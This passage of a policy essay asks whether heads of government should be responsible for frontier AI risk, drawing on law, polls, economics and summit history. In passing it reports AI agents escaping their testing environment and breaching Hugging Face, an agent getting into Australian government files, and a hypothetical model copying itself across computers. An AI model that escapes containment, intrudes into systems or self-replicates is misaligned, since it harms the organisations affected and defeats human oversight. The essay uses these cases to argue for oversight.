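In an invented example, a company is worth £200 billion and a disaster would cost £5 trillion. Three more months of testing would cost the company £1 billion and reduce the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is £5 billion, five times the cost. But the expected benefit to the company is only £200 million, a fifth of the cost, so a company that looked only at its accounts would skip the tests. It would also skip any equally effective precaution that cost between £200 million and £5 billion.

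A real company may well spend more than the formula predicts, because its executives have reputations and families and would die in an extinction like everyone else. It could also spend less, because it may lose much less than V if nobody can prove that its model caused the harm. Competition makes the problem worse, because part of the £1 billion is probably revenue that would go to a rival during the delay, which is a loss to the company but not to society. In 2023, Sunak described this pressure as an incentive to build the best models quickest, and concluded that developers should not be marking their own homework.

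Excluding unsafe companies from the market, as Aguirre proposes, could make skipping the tests more expensive than running them even though d is tiny, because the penalty doesn't depend on a disaster happening. Suppose a regulator has a 1% chance of catching the company if it skips the tests, and exclusion would wipe out its whole value. Skipping them then has an expected cost of £2 billion from the penalty alone, twice the price of the tests.

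This is a strong argument for public authority over developers. But the regulator in the example could do its job without the prime minister deciding individual cases, provided it had a statute, inspectors and the willingness to use its powers. Drug regulators refuse medicines without asking the head of government.

### Who writes rules for everyone

A safety rule for frontier models determines how much risk other people must live with, and those people cannot vote out a lab's chief executive. This was Altman's main point at the Security Council. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that "governments accountable to the people they serve" should shape the most important decisions, rather than labs in San Francisco alone. At Évian he had said, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules."

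An elected leader is chosen by the voters of one country, but a rule that American or French voters approve of may also determine which AI systems people in Kenya can use and what dangers they face. Still, a government that answers to some of the people affected has a better claim to set such rules than a company that answers to its investors.

Polls suggest that Americans want AI rules but are less sure who should write them. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of American adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Only 54% thought the US government should write rules for the companies, and about as many thought the companies should work together on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Victoria Balara, May 2026) reported on a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 40% called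 it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent.

People who want the government to act do not necessarily expect it to act well. Majorities across age groups and education levels doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. But the companies do not gain much from this doubt. Chris Anderson, one of the pollsters, said in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* that voters were asking whether too much power now sits in institutions "largely outside of public accountability".

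These questions were about the federal government, and in the United States Congress makes the laws, so the answers are at most indirect evidence about what people want from a president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The most likely explanation is that a Republican was president. If so, people's trust in the government to regulate AI depends partly on who leads it, but that doesn't show that the president should be responsible for regulating it.

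### The legal duty to protect life

Three legal scholars in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to act. They start from the right to life, which is part of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and of the European and American human rights conventions. These treaties bind states and place no direct duty on a company such as OpenAI. But besides refraining from killing people, states have a positive obligation to protect them from threats that others create, including private companies. Courts have applied this obligation even to natural disasters, so it would not exclude an AI system acting against everyone's intentions.

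This step of the argument is harder because nobody has a reliable probability for human extinction from AI. Druzin and his co-authors therefore rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that human rights bodies have already adopted it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered the danger to Torres Strait islanders from sea levels 10 to 15 years in the future.

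That case gives their argument only limited support. The Committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because the country still had time to protect them. A government could use the same reasoning about AI as long as the worst dangers seemed some years away.

The European case law is firmest on dangers that authorities can identify. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip on the edge of Istanbul, which caused a landslide that buried the slum housing below and killed 39 people. According to its guide to environmental cases, the European Court of Human Rights used the judgment to clarify that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", in which life may be at stake. The duty applies especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature, and it can also apply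 where nobody has died, if the risk is serious, "real and immediate".

What the authorities knew matters too. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection of particular people, the Court asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of the risk. Leaders have made it harder for their governments to plead ignorance of AI risks. Britain published its own analysis of them in October 2023, including an assessment by its intelligence services, and the Bletchley Declaration followed within days. A court might not treat a summit declaration as proof of an immediate risk, but a government that had signed one could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

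Of the European Court of Human Rights' rulings, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) goes furthest in requiring states to act despite uncertainty. Criminals had dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in Campania for years. According to Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the Court's work, the judges held that the state still had a duty to protect people even if it was uncertain how the pollution had affected a particular applicant's health. But the waste was known to exist, whereas people disagree about whether a disaster from loss of control of AI can happen at all. In its 2024 judgment on Swiss climate policy, the Court could rely on the findings of the UN's climate panel. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its findings might one day serve a similar purpose.

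Human rights claims are also harder to bring across borders. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats that arise on its territory and harm people elsewhere, and they cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in support. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, in a climate case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It accepted that each state bears a share of responsibility for climate change, but held that the other 32 did not have jurisdiction over people living in Portugal. A patient in Portugal whose hospital failed after an attack with a British model would face a similar obstacle in suing Britain. If the model were American, the Court could not hear a case against the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention.

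Some scholars think the precautionary principle should not govern AI policy. The law professor John McGinnis objects that regulation would sacrifice large and certain benefits to guard against a risk experts disagree about. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also acknowledge a weaker reading, in which the principle permits precaution but does not require it. Even this weaker reading would help a government whose trading partners complained about its restrictions on foreign models.

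The legal argument seems strong for attacks on hospitals or help with weapons, where investigators can show that a danger exists, but unsettled for extinction. The core of the obligation is to assess the risk and to set up laws and supervision that could prevent the harm. States can choose how to do this, for example through licensing or inspection, but trusting an industry to regulate itself would probably not be enough. Dimitris Xenos points out in *Asserting the Right to Life* that the Convention imposes positive duties on states because exclusive reliance on self-regulation had failed to prevent violations.

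None of this singles out the head of government. In the Campania case, the Court gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. The respondent was the Italian state, and its parliament, ministries and regional authorities could all help it comply or cause it to fail.

### When departments disagree

The dangers Sunak listed in 2023 included chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. Dealing with them would involve the defence, health, interior and finance ministries, and disputes between ministries usually go to the head of government.

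Suppose a model is unusually good at designing proteins. The health ministry wants researchers to have it because it might lead to new medicines. The defence ministry wants it locked away, the police want the company's records of who has used it, and the finance ministry fears that investors will leave the country. Each ministry is doing its job, and a regulator would find it hard to choose between them because most of what they care about lies outside its mandate.

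The American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's most powerful models, in force during the Évian summit, was a real decision of this kind. Officials cited national security, but some of the harm fell on allies. Macron accepted that such models could pose security risks but called the ban "a bad thing" in certain respects, Financial Express reported. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, concluded that countries should depend less on a small number of AI providers. A security official has little reason to worry about an American company's sales in Canada, but a president is supposed to consider them along with security.

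However, the claim that only the leader can overrule every department is too strong as a general rule. Under Article 65 of Germany's constitution, the chancellor sets general policy, but ministers run their own departments and the Cabinet settles disputes between them. Switzerland has a council of seven instead of a single head of government. The argument supports making the final decision at the centre of government, which usually but not always means one person. That person could leave the daily work to a minister if the other departments believed the leader would back the minister's decisions.

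### Promises between states

A government may be willing to impose expensive tests on its own developers only if other governments do the same. Otherwise it bears the cost while the danger continues to grow abroad. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that this was a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Companies cannot solve this problem, because a company like Anthropic can promise to test its own models but not that a Chinese competitor will do the same, or that the American government will let inspectors in.

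Formally, a state can make a promise to another state without involving its leader. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to conclude a treaty without showing written authority, which anyone else normally needs. France and Britain both sent foreign ministers to the Security Council meeting, and either minister could have signed an agreement if there had been one.

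A leader's advantage is mainly political, because only a leader can easily trade concessions on AI for concessions on other issues. When Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, AI was on the same agenda as trade and security. Their governments had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. An AI minister negotiating alone could not have offered lower tariffs in exchange for prompt notification.

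A leader can also prevent an agreement. Two days before he met Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the same position at the Security Council. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and he urged governments to build expertise at home. Sunak had given much the same reason in 2023 for delaying laws. No one below Trump could have reversed the American position on the government's behalf.

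This is probably the best argument for making the leader personally responsible, but it covers only the part of the problem that crosses borders. Many treaties also need a parliament's approval before they bind anyone, and the leader's successor may take a different view of them. Amodei warned the Council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone."

### Decisions within hours

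Altman told the Security Council that AI could advance faster than institutions can respond. The UN is a good example of a slow institution. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, commenting on an earlier Security Council debate, said that many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams". National parliaments are usually quicker, but they may still need days to pass an urgent law.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto rented computers in its own country and two others. Someone has to order the companies that own the computers to switch them off. Someone also has to warn the other two governments and decide whether hospitals should disconnect from the internet. A regulator may only have the power to give the order, and only to companies in its own country. The head of government can authorise everything the law allows and call the other leaders.

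It is less clear that the head of government should make each of these decisions. A prime minister may be asleep or on a plane at the time, and will probably know little about the model. If the decision has to be made within an hour, it seems better to let an official act at once, under powers and limits that the leader approved beforehand, and to inform the leader immediately. The leader would then do most of their work months before the emergency, by approving the emergency plan, making sure that the legal powers exist, and taking part in exercises to test the plan.

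Even a head of government with a well-rehearsed chain of command cannot respond quickly until somebody notices the problem and raises the alarm. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters in New York on 23 September 2026 that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June, about three months earlier, and reached files that were not public. It is hard to tell from his remarks how soon officials knew.

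When OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems that summer, Hugging Face had to respond first. Delangue told the Security Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted. A phone call from a president would hardly have helped that night, but an earlier decision about which tools defenders may use might have.

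### Why companies ask to be governed

Companies that ask for regulation invite suspicion because they may want rules that favour them over their competitors, or want someone else to take the blame after a disaster. This matters for the case above because Sunak based his call to act partly on the developers' own warnings. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, did much the same at the Security Council when he said governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right".

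Altman has fairly consistently called for an international body, but the form he proposes has changed. In the spring of 2023, he and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In New Delhi in February 2026, he was still calling for something like the nuclear agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July, he preferred an American-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to the countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

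Such a forum could reduce the danger, but it could also suit OpenAI well, since the company's own government would lead it and countries that wanted the company's best models would have to join. Companies that give their models away would presumably fit in badly. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told the Security Council that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself". Both men may be sincere, but each is recommending something that would help his company. A government should therefore treat their detailed advice with more caution than their general warning.

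Bengio urged citizens and governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices," he told the Council, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports. Amodei did promise that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. If he means it, competition limits his choices less than the industry often suggests. But if he can't keep the promise once a rival pulls ahead, that is another reason for rules that bind the rival too.

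Governments can take responsibility for frontier AI risks without relieving companies of theirs. A ministry that licenses a chemical plant has a duty to inspect it, and the owner still has a duty to prevent explosions. Aguirre's list keeps both duties by combining licensing with liability for companies and their executives. A proposal for licensing alone deserves more suspicion, because a developer could later cite the government's approval as a defence.

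The case for public authority doesn't depend on the companies' good faith. The calculation with C, d, L and V assumes that a developer cares only about its own money, and The Elders reached a similar conclusion with no AI company executive among the signatories, although one signatory, Kate Crawford, works for Microsoft's research arm. The companies' motives matter more when officials start writing the rules. Officials can test a company's proposal by asking what the company would lose under it, and in particular whether a regulator could use it to refuse the company's next model.

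## Why might heads of government be the wrong people to hold it?

A government could accept that AI companies need public oversight and still not want the prime minister to be responsible for it. Elections may give leaders little reason to prevent disasters. Many leaders leave office within a few years, few can judge a technical finding about a model, and some want to use the most dangerous systems themselves. If a leader takes responsibility for the risks, companies may also find it easier to avoid taking responsibility themselves.

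### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from a study of American natural disasters, Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They then compared each kind of spending with the county-level vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Because counties differ in how they usually vote and how often they flood, they looked at changes within each county over time. They also allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

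Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, and each extra vote cost an average of about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet increasing it by 1% cost about $6.7 million over two election cycles and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next one, or $7.37 for each dollar. Over the whole life of the projects, after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the average benefit at about $15 per dollar. The next project would probably achieve less if agencies had already paid for the most urgent ones. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

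Presidents won no votes for flood defences even when the projects began and ended within one term, so the lack of credit can't be put down to slow projects that a successor opens. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, and not when it helped local governments to clear debris. This is a bad sign for AI, because testing a model doesn't give money to individuals.

Later research suggests that voters are less short-sighted than this. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Of these, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention brought a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.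 Real votes also suggest support for prevention, though the sample is small. Voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

Both findings can be true, because the researchers told survey respondents what the governor had done, whereas voters in a real election often don't know. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials underestimate the public's interest in prevention and so don't publicise their work on it.

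For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the incentives probably resemble those for floods. A prime minister gets more news coverage for sending money to hospitals after an attack than for funding the tests that prevent one. The comparison works less well for loss of control. Floods recur, so voters can learn from them, and governments can compensate the victims, but the worst AI disasters may not allow for either.

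AI may also be more visible to voters than a levee. According to Healy and Malhotra, the government did spend heavily, perhaps too heavily, on airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because every passenger could see it. Most American voters already call AI regulation urgent, so leaders may have a reason to act. But leaders would also have a reason to prefer visible measures to useful ones, and a summit is more visible than a testing laboratory. Public attention also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two questions were different, which explains some of the fall but hardly all of it.

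Electoral incentives are a reason to give some of the work to people who do not stand for election. They are not a reason to prefer a minister to a prime minister, since both depend on the same voters. Unelected officials still need an elected government to fund them, so the leader's incentives still matter when budgets are set.

### Leaders leave

Rishi Sunak left office eight months after he hosted the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer succeeded him, and Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer. Burnham was Britain's third prime minister in less than three years and, according to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026), its seventh in a decade.

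When Burnham broke up Sunak's technology department, only part of its work went to the business ministry. Online safety went to the culture ministry, and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation* noted that Burnham had also replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, though one of the replacements had worked there until June.

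Heloise Dunlop, who works for the same think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT systems, salary adjustments and lost productivity. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that one consultant had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Ball also questioned how much of AI policy the AI minister would oversee, and thought that every minister, or none, could end up owning it. A leader can therefore disrupt the work even while giving AI more attention.

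An American president has cancelled a predecessor's AI policy. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had made the policy by executive order.

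These cases show that a leader's personal policy is fragile, but leaders can also create things that outlast them. The institute Sunak announced in 2023 has survived two changes of prime minister, though its name and home have changed. A law lasts longer still, because a successor has to win a vote to repeal it. American states have passed several on frontier AI. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three of them called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A new governor could not repeal such a law alone, although Congress could override it.

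Giving the responsibility to ministers or companies wouldn't reliably provide continuity either, because ministers often leave when the leader does and companies reorganise. OpenAI's 2023 plan for frontier risks relied partly on its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. OpenAI has since disbanded the team (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance at the Frontier*). Some turnover is also necessary for accountability, because leaders whom nobody could remove would have little need to explain their decisions.

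### Which tasks suit officials

Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy. A plan is time-inconsistent when someone has a good reason to announce it and, later, a good reason to break it. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and unions and employers agree on wages for the coming year. The government can then let prices rise a little, which makes labour cheaper in real terms and raises employment before an election. But the unions have seen this before, so they ask for higher wages at the start. The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs, although the government would have preferred to keep its promise.

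Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society could do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, and by preventing politicians from overruling that person. A promise to keep inflation low then becomes believable because the central banker doesn't have to win an election.

Licensing AI models could produce the same problem. Suppose a government announces that it will refuse any model that fails its safety tests. A developer spends £10 billion on training a model, which then narrowly fails in an election year. Refusing it would mean losing jobs and investment, and would only slightly reduce the chance of a disaster. If the developer expects the government to give way, it has less reason to spend money on safety during training. An official whose reputation depends on applying the tests properly would be harder to persuade than a head of government.

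Time inconsistency can't settle the matter alone. Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, point out that tax and spending policy is full of broken promises, yet societies do not hand it to independent officials. They built a model to find out which tasks suit each kind of policymaker. The result of a policy, y, depends on the policymaker's ability θ, effort a and luck ε:

y = θ + a + ε

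Policymakers choose how hard to work before they know how able they are at the task, and the public can see the result but not what produced it. An official wants other professionals to think highly of their talent, so every improvement in the result is valuable to them. A politician wants only to do well enough to win re-election, and gains nothing from doing better.

Let σθ² be the variance of ability, meaning how much policymakers differ in talent for the task, and let σε² be the variance of luck. If both policymakers value their prizes equally, the reward for a little extra effort is:

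- σθ² / (σθ² + σε²) for the official;
- 1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²)) for the politician.

If the variance of luck is 1 and ability hardly varies, with a variance of 0.1, the reward for extra effort is about 0.09 for the official and 0.38 for the politician. If the variance of ability is 4, the figures are 0.80 and 0.18. The levels depend on how much each person values the prize, but the direction of the change does not. When ability varies widely, the official works harder because a good result is strong evidence of talent, while the politician works less because the election depends more on things that effort cannot change.

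A longer working paper by the two economists, also called *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, adds that politicians do better when the public's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when a decision affects many other policies and requires compensating the losers. Officials do better when time inconsistency is a problem, or when small but powerful groups have a lot at stake.

Model testing suits officials by nearly every criterion. It takes rare skill to tell whether a model failed at a dangerous task because it was incapable or because the tester prompted it badly. A prime minister could not improve the finding, but could press officials to change it.

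Licensing involves two decisions. The first is how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines or faster growth. This depends more on values than on expertise, so a parliament or an elected government should decide it. The second is whether a particular model meets the standard. There are good reasons to leave this to an independent body, because the question is technical, a handful of rich companies have an enormous interest in the answer, and a government may be tempted to break its commitment to the standard.

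The power to halt a deployment is harder to assign. If hospitals and banks already depend on the model, switching it off will hurt people in many parts of the economy, and only an elected government can weigh those losses and compensate people for them. But the threat of a halt is time-inconsistent, because carrying it out does more harm as more people rely on the model. A reasonable compromise would let an independent body suspend a model for a few days, then require the leader to confirm or lift the suspension and give reasons.

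The comparison with central banks has limits. A central banker has a clear target, and everyone can look up the inflation rate, but a testing body has no equivalent number. If no disaster happens, the tests may have worked, or there may have been no danger.

Officials' concern for their reputations can also be a problem. Alesina and Tabellini assume that officials want to look competent to possible future employers. For someone who tests frontier models, those employers may well be OpenAI or Anthropic. This incentive still serves the public if the companies want to hire rigorous testers, but it works against the public if they prefer lenient ones. A rule could make testers wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they had examined, though it might also discourage good candidates from becoming testers.

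### A power that leaders may want for themselves

In September 2026, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. Presidents can act quickly and they answer to voters, which may be what he meant, but a safeguard that consists of one person's judgement gives no protection when that person is wrong. It also leaves the same power to the next president, whom voters have not yet chosen.

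A leader who can stop a dangerous model can also threaten the company that built it. Emergency powers make this worse because they let leaders act first and seek approval later. Acting first may be necessary if a model is copying itself across the internet. But the leader often decides when an emergency begins and ends. AI companies now report alarming incidents often enough that a leader could justify keeping emergency powers for years.

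Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a government should not publish the questions that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. But secrecy would also let an official block a model because its developer had criticised the president, while claiming to act on safety grounds.

Such abuse may already have happened. A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* wrote that a federal judge had found the American government's most powerful enforcement effort against an AI company in 2026 to be probably illegal retaliation for speech. This is a second-hand account in a collection of business opinions, so it is weak evidence of how often it happens, but it illustrates why courts need to be able to review such orders. The contributor also argued that a central switch would fail because people can copy and alter a model's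 weights, and preferred independent audits with strong enforcement.

Leaders who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release may also want to use it for their own purposes. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software endangers hospitals, but it would also be useful to an intelligence service. A leader could keep it from the public for good reasons and then use it against foreign governments, or against journalists and opponents at home.

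A milder conflict arises when the same office promotes AI and checks it. Burnham's new AI Taskforce is supposed to use AI to increase growth and strengthen public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also takes over responsibility for the AI Security Institute. This gives the institute a short route to the prime minister for its warnings, but a finding that delayed a popular project would embarrass the institute's own boss.

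If the leader did not hold this power, it would probably pass to company executives or security agencies, whom voters cannot remove. It seems better for the leader to hold it under strict limits. A law could require the independent body to find a specified danger before the government could halt a model for longer than a few days. It could also make every order expire unless parliament renewed it, allow the developer to appeal to a court, and let a parliamentary committee see the secret evidence.

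Requiring an independent finding would make it harder for a leader to punish a critic, but it would also delay a leader who had noticed a real danger that the testers missed. Letting the leader act alone for a few days would cover most emergencies. Because a leader could frighten a company in that time, the developer would need quick access to a judge.

### Whether companies get off lightly

Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis warned the G7 leaders at Évian that companies should not govern frontier models alone (Capacity, *Tech titans caution G7*, 2026). If leaders accept this responsibility, the companies may find it easier to share the blame.

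AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, made a related argument in reply to the leaders' September 2026 call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the effort to protect society, according to cash.ch. But he said politicians had misunderstood the problem, because people were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on as before.

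Spielkamp said the European Union and the American government could act immediately by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thought the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

AlgorithmWatch objects that talk of enormous dangers can go together with very gentle treatment of companies. Its *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* gives the example of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, who in September 2023 repeated the companies' warning about existential risk and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules those companies had designed. In an AlgorithmWatch position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said that they took both short-term and long-term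 risks from powerful AI seriously.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement can begin sooner than a treaty. Personal penalties would also get round the problem that a company can't lose more than it is worth, because an executive who might go to prison has a reason to be careful however small the company is.

Still, existing law may not cover as much as he suggests. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors might need a legislature to create a new offence of recklessness. A civil claim for negligence would not require intent, but the victim would have to prove what the developer should have done. American and European courts also cannot easily punish a developer in a country that refuses to cooperate, so a treaty would still be useful.

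A leader who takes on responsibility need not reduce the company's share, although both sides sometimes argue as if this must happen. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political philosopher David Miller discusses several connections that can give someone a special duty to put a bad situation right, including having caused it, having benefited from it and being able to remedy it. He does not think that one of these always outweighs the others. Miller is writing about harm that already exists, such as poverty, but the same connections are useful for deciding who should prevent a harm.

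Developers have all three connections to frontier AI risk. They build the models, earn most of the money from them, and can test them or switch them off. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital causes harm more directly, but this doesn't excuse a developer who ignored an obvious weakness in the safeguards. Governments usually contribute less to the risk, though they do add to it if they pay for data centres or remove safety rules. They benefit through taxes, growth and military power. Their strongest connection is capacity, because only they can make rules for every developer in their territory.

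This gives companies and governments different duties, and each can be fully responsible for its own. Suppose a lorry with bad brakes crashes. The owner knew about the brakes, the driver skipped the morning check, and an inspector passed the lorry without looking underneath. Any of the three could have prevented the crash, so none of them is excused because the other two could have prevented it too.

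Compensation is an exception. If the crash caused £1 million of damage, the victims should receive £1 million, not £3 million, so a court may have to divide the amount among those responsible. Duties don't have to be divided this way, though it is easy to assume they do. A leader who takes charge of frontier AI risk doesn't reduce the developer's duties unless the government also agrees to pay for the damage.

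### Dividing the responsibility

Proposals for governing AI differ widely in who they assign the work to. Narayanan and colleagues, at a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five of them. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave nearly all the tasks to its own teams, with some help from outside testers and a safety board it shared with Microsoft. The AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups, also in 2023, wanted federal agencies to enforce existing law and Congress to prohibit unacceptable uses. They also wanted developers to prove they were complying and independent auditors to have full access to data. Neither plan named the president as responsible for any task.

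Dividing responsibility three ways would answer most of the objections. The head of government would be accountable for the system, an independent body would be responsible for judging models, and the developer would be liable for harm.

The leader would make sure the system works by proposing the laws, funding the testing body, settling disputes between ministries and negotiating with other countries. The leader would also have to explain any decision to overrule the body's advice. Parliament could ask the prime minister why the testers had too few computers, or why a post had been empty for six months. A prime minister can answer such questions without knowing how a neural network works.

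The independent body would decide whether a model met the standard. Its directors would need fixed terms that did not end when the leader left, a multi-year budget, and a legal right to examine models before and after release. They should publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker. Britain's institute has much of the expertise but not this independence, since a new prime minister could move it to the prime minister's office in the first week. The leader would still answer for a body that was lazy or too friendly with the companies, because somebody has to be responsible for appointing its directors.

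Developers would have to pay for the harm their models caused, even if they held a licence. They usually know more about their models than any inspector does, and if a licence protected them from paying, they would have little reason to look for dangers the tests had missed. Developers whose models had passed every test might still object that this is unfair. Compulsory insurance could help to pay the victims, although no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

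The three parts would all apply if a developer refused to shut down a model. Suppose the independent body suspended the model, the head of government lifted the suspension, and the model went on to cripple a hospital network. The head of government would have to explain that decision to parliament, and the developer would still have to compensate the hospitals.

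## Do leaders' forums put speculative risks ahead of present harms?

A leader can take responsibility for frontier AI and still worry about the wrong dangers. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made this argument in an open letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. It came from the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and was also signed by Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American and European trade union confederations.

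The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about distant dangers from frontier AI. They wanted leaders to deal with algorithms that fire workers, lenders that judge applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and a handful of companies squeezing out artists and small firms. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias "on a massive scale". The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would provide a basis for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss.

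Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar case at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

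Harris used "existential" in two senses, since losing a healthcare plan can ruin a life but does not end humanity. Her comparison doesn't show that the two are equally bad, but she didn't need it to, because a government has a duty to protect people from both. She also said that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons "demand global action".

Sunak's government had deliberately narrowed the summit's scope. The summit would cover only misuse and loss of control, and the organisers had explicitly excluded bias, misinformation, discrimination and job losses, according to *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* by Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The declaration was somewhat broader than the programme. Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, was pleased that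 it mentioned disinformation, which he thought "more pressing than speculation about existential risk", according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*.

Critics make four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. They say that frontier risks lack evidence, that focusing on them draws attention away from present harms, that this agenda suits large AI companies, and that the people harmed by AI have no say in it.

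### The evidence in 2023

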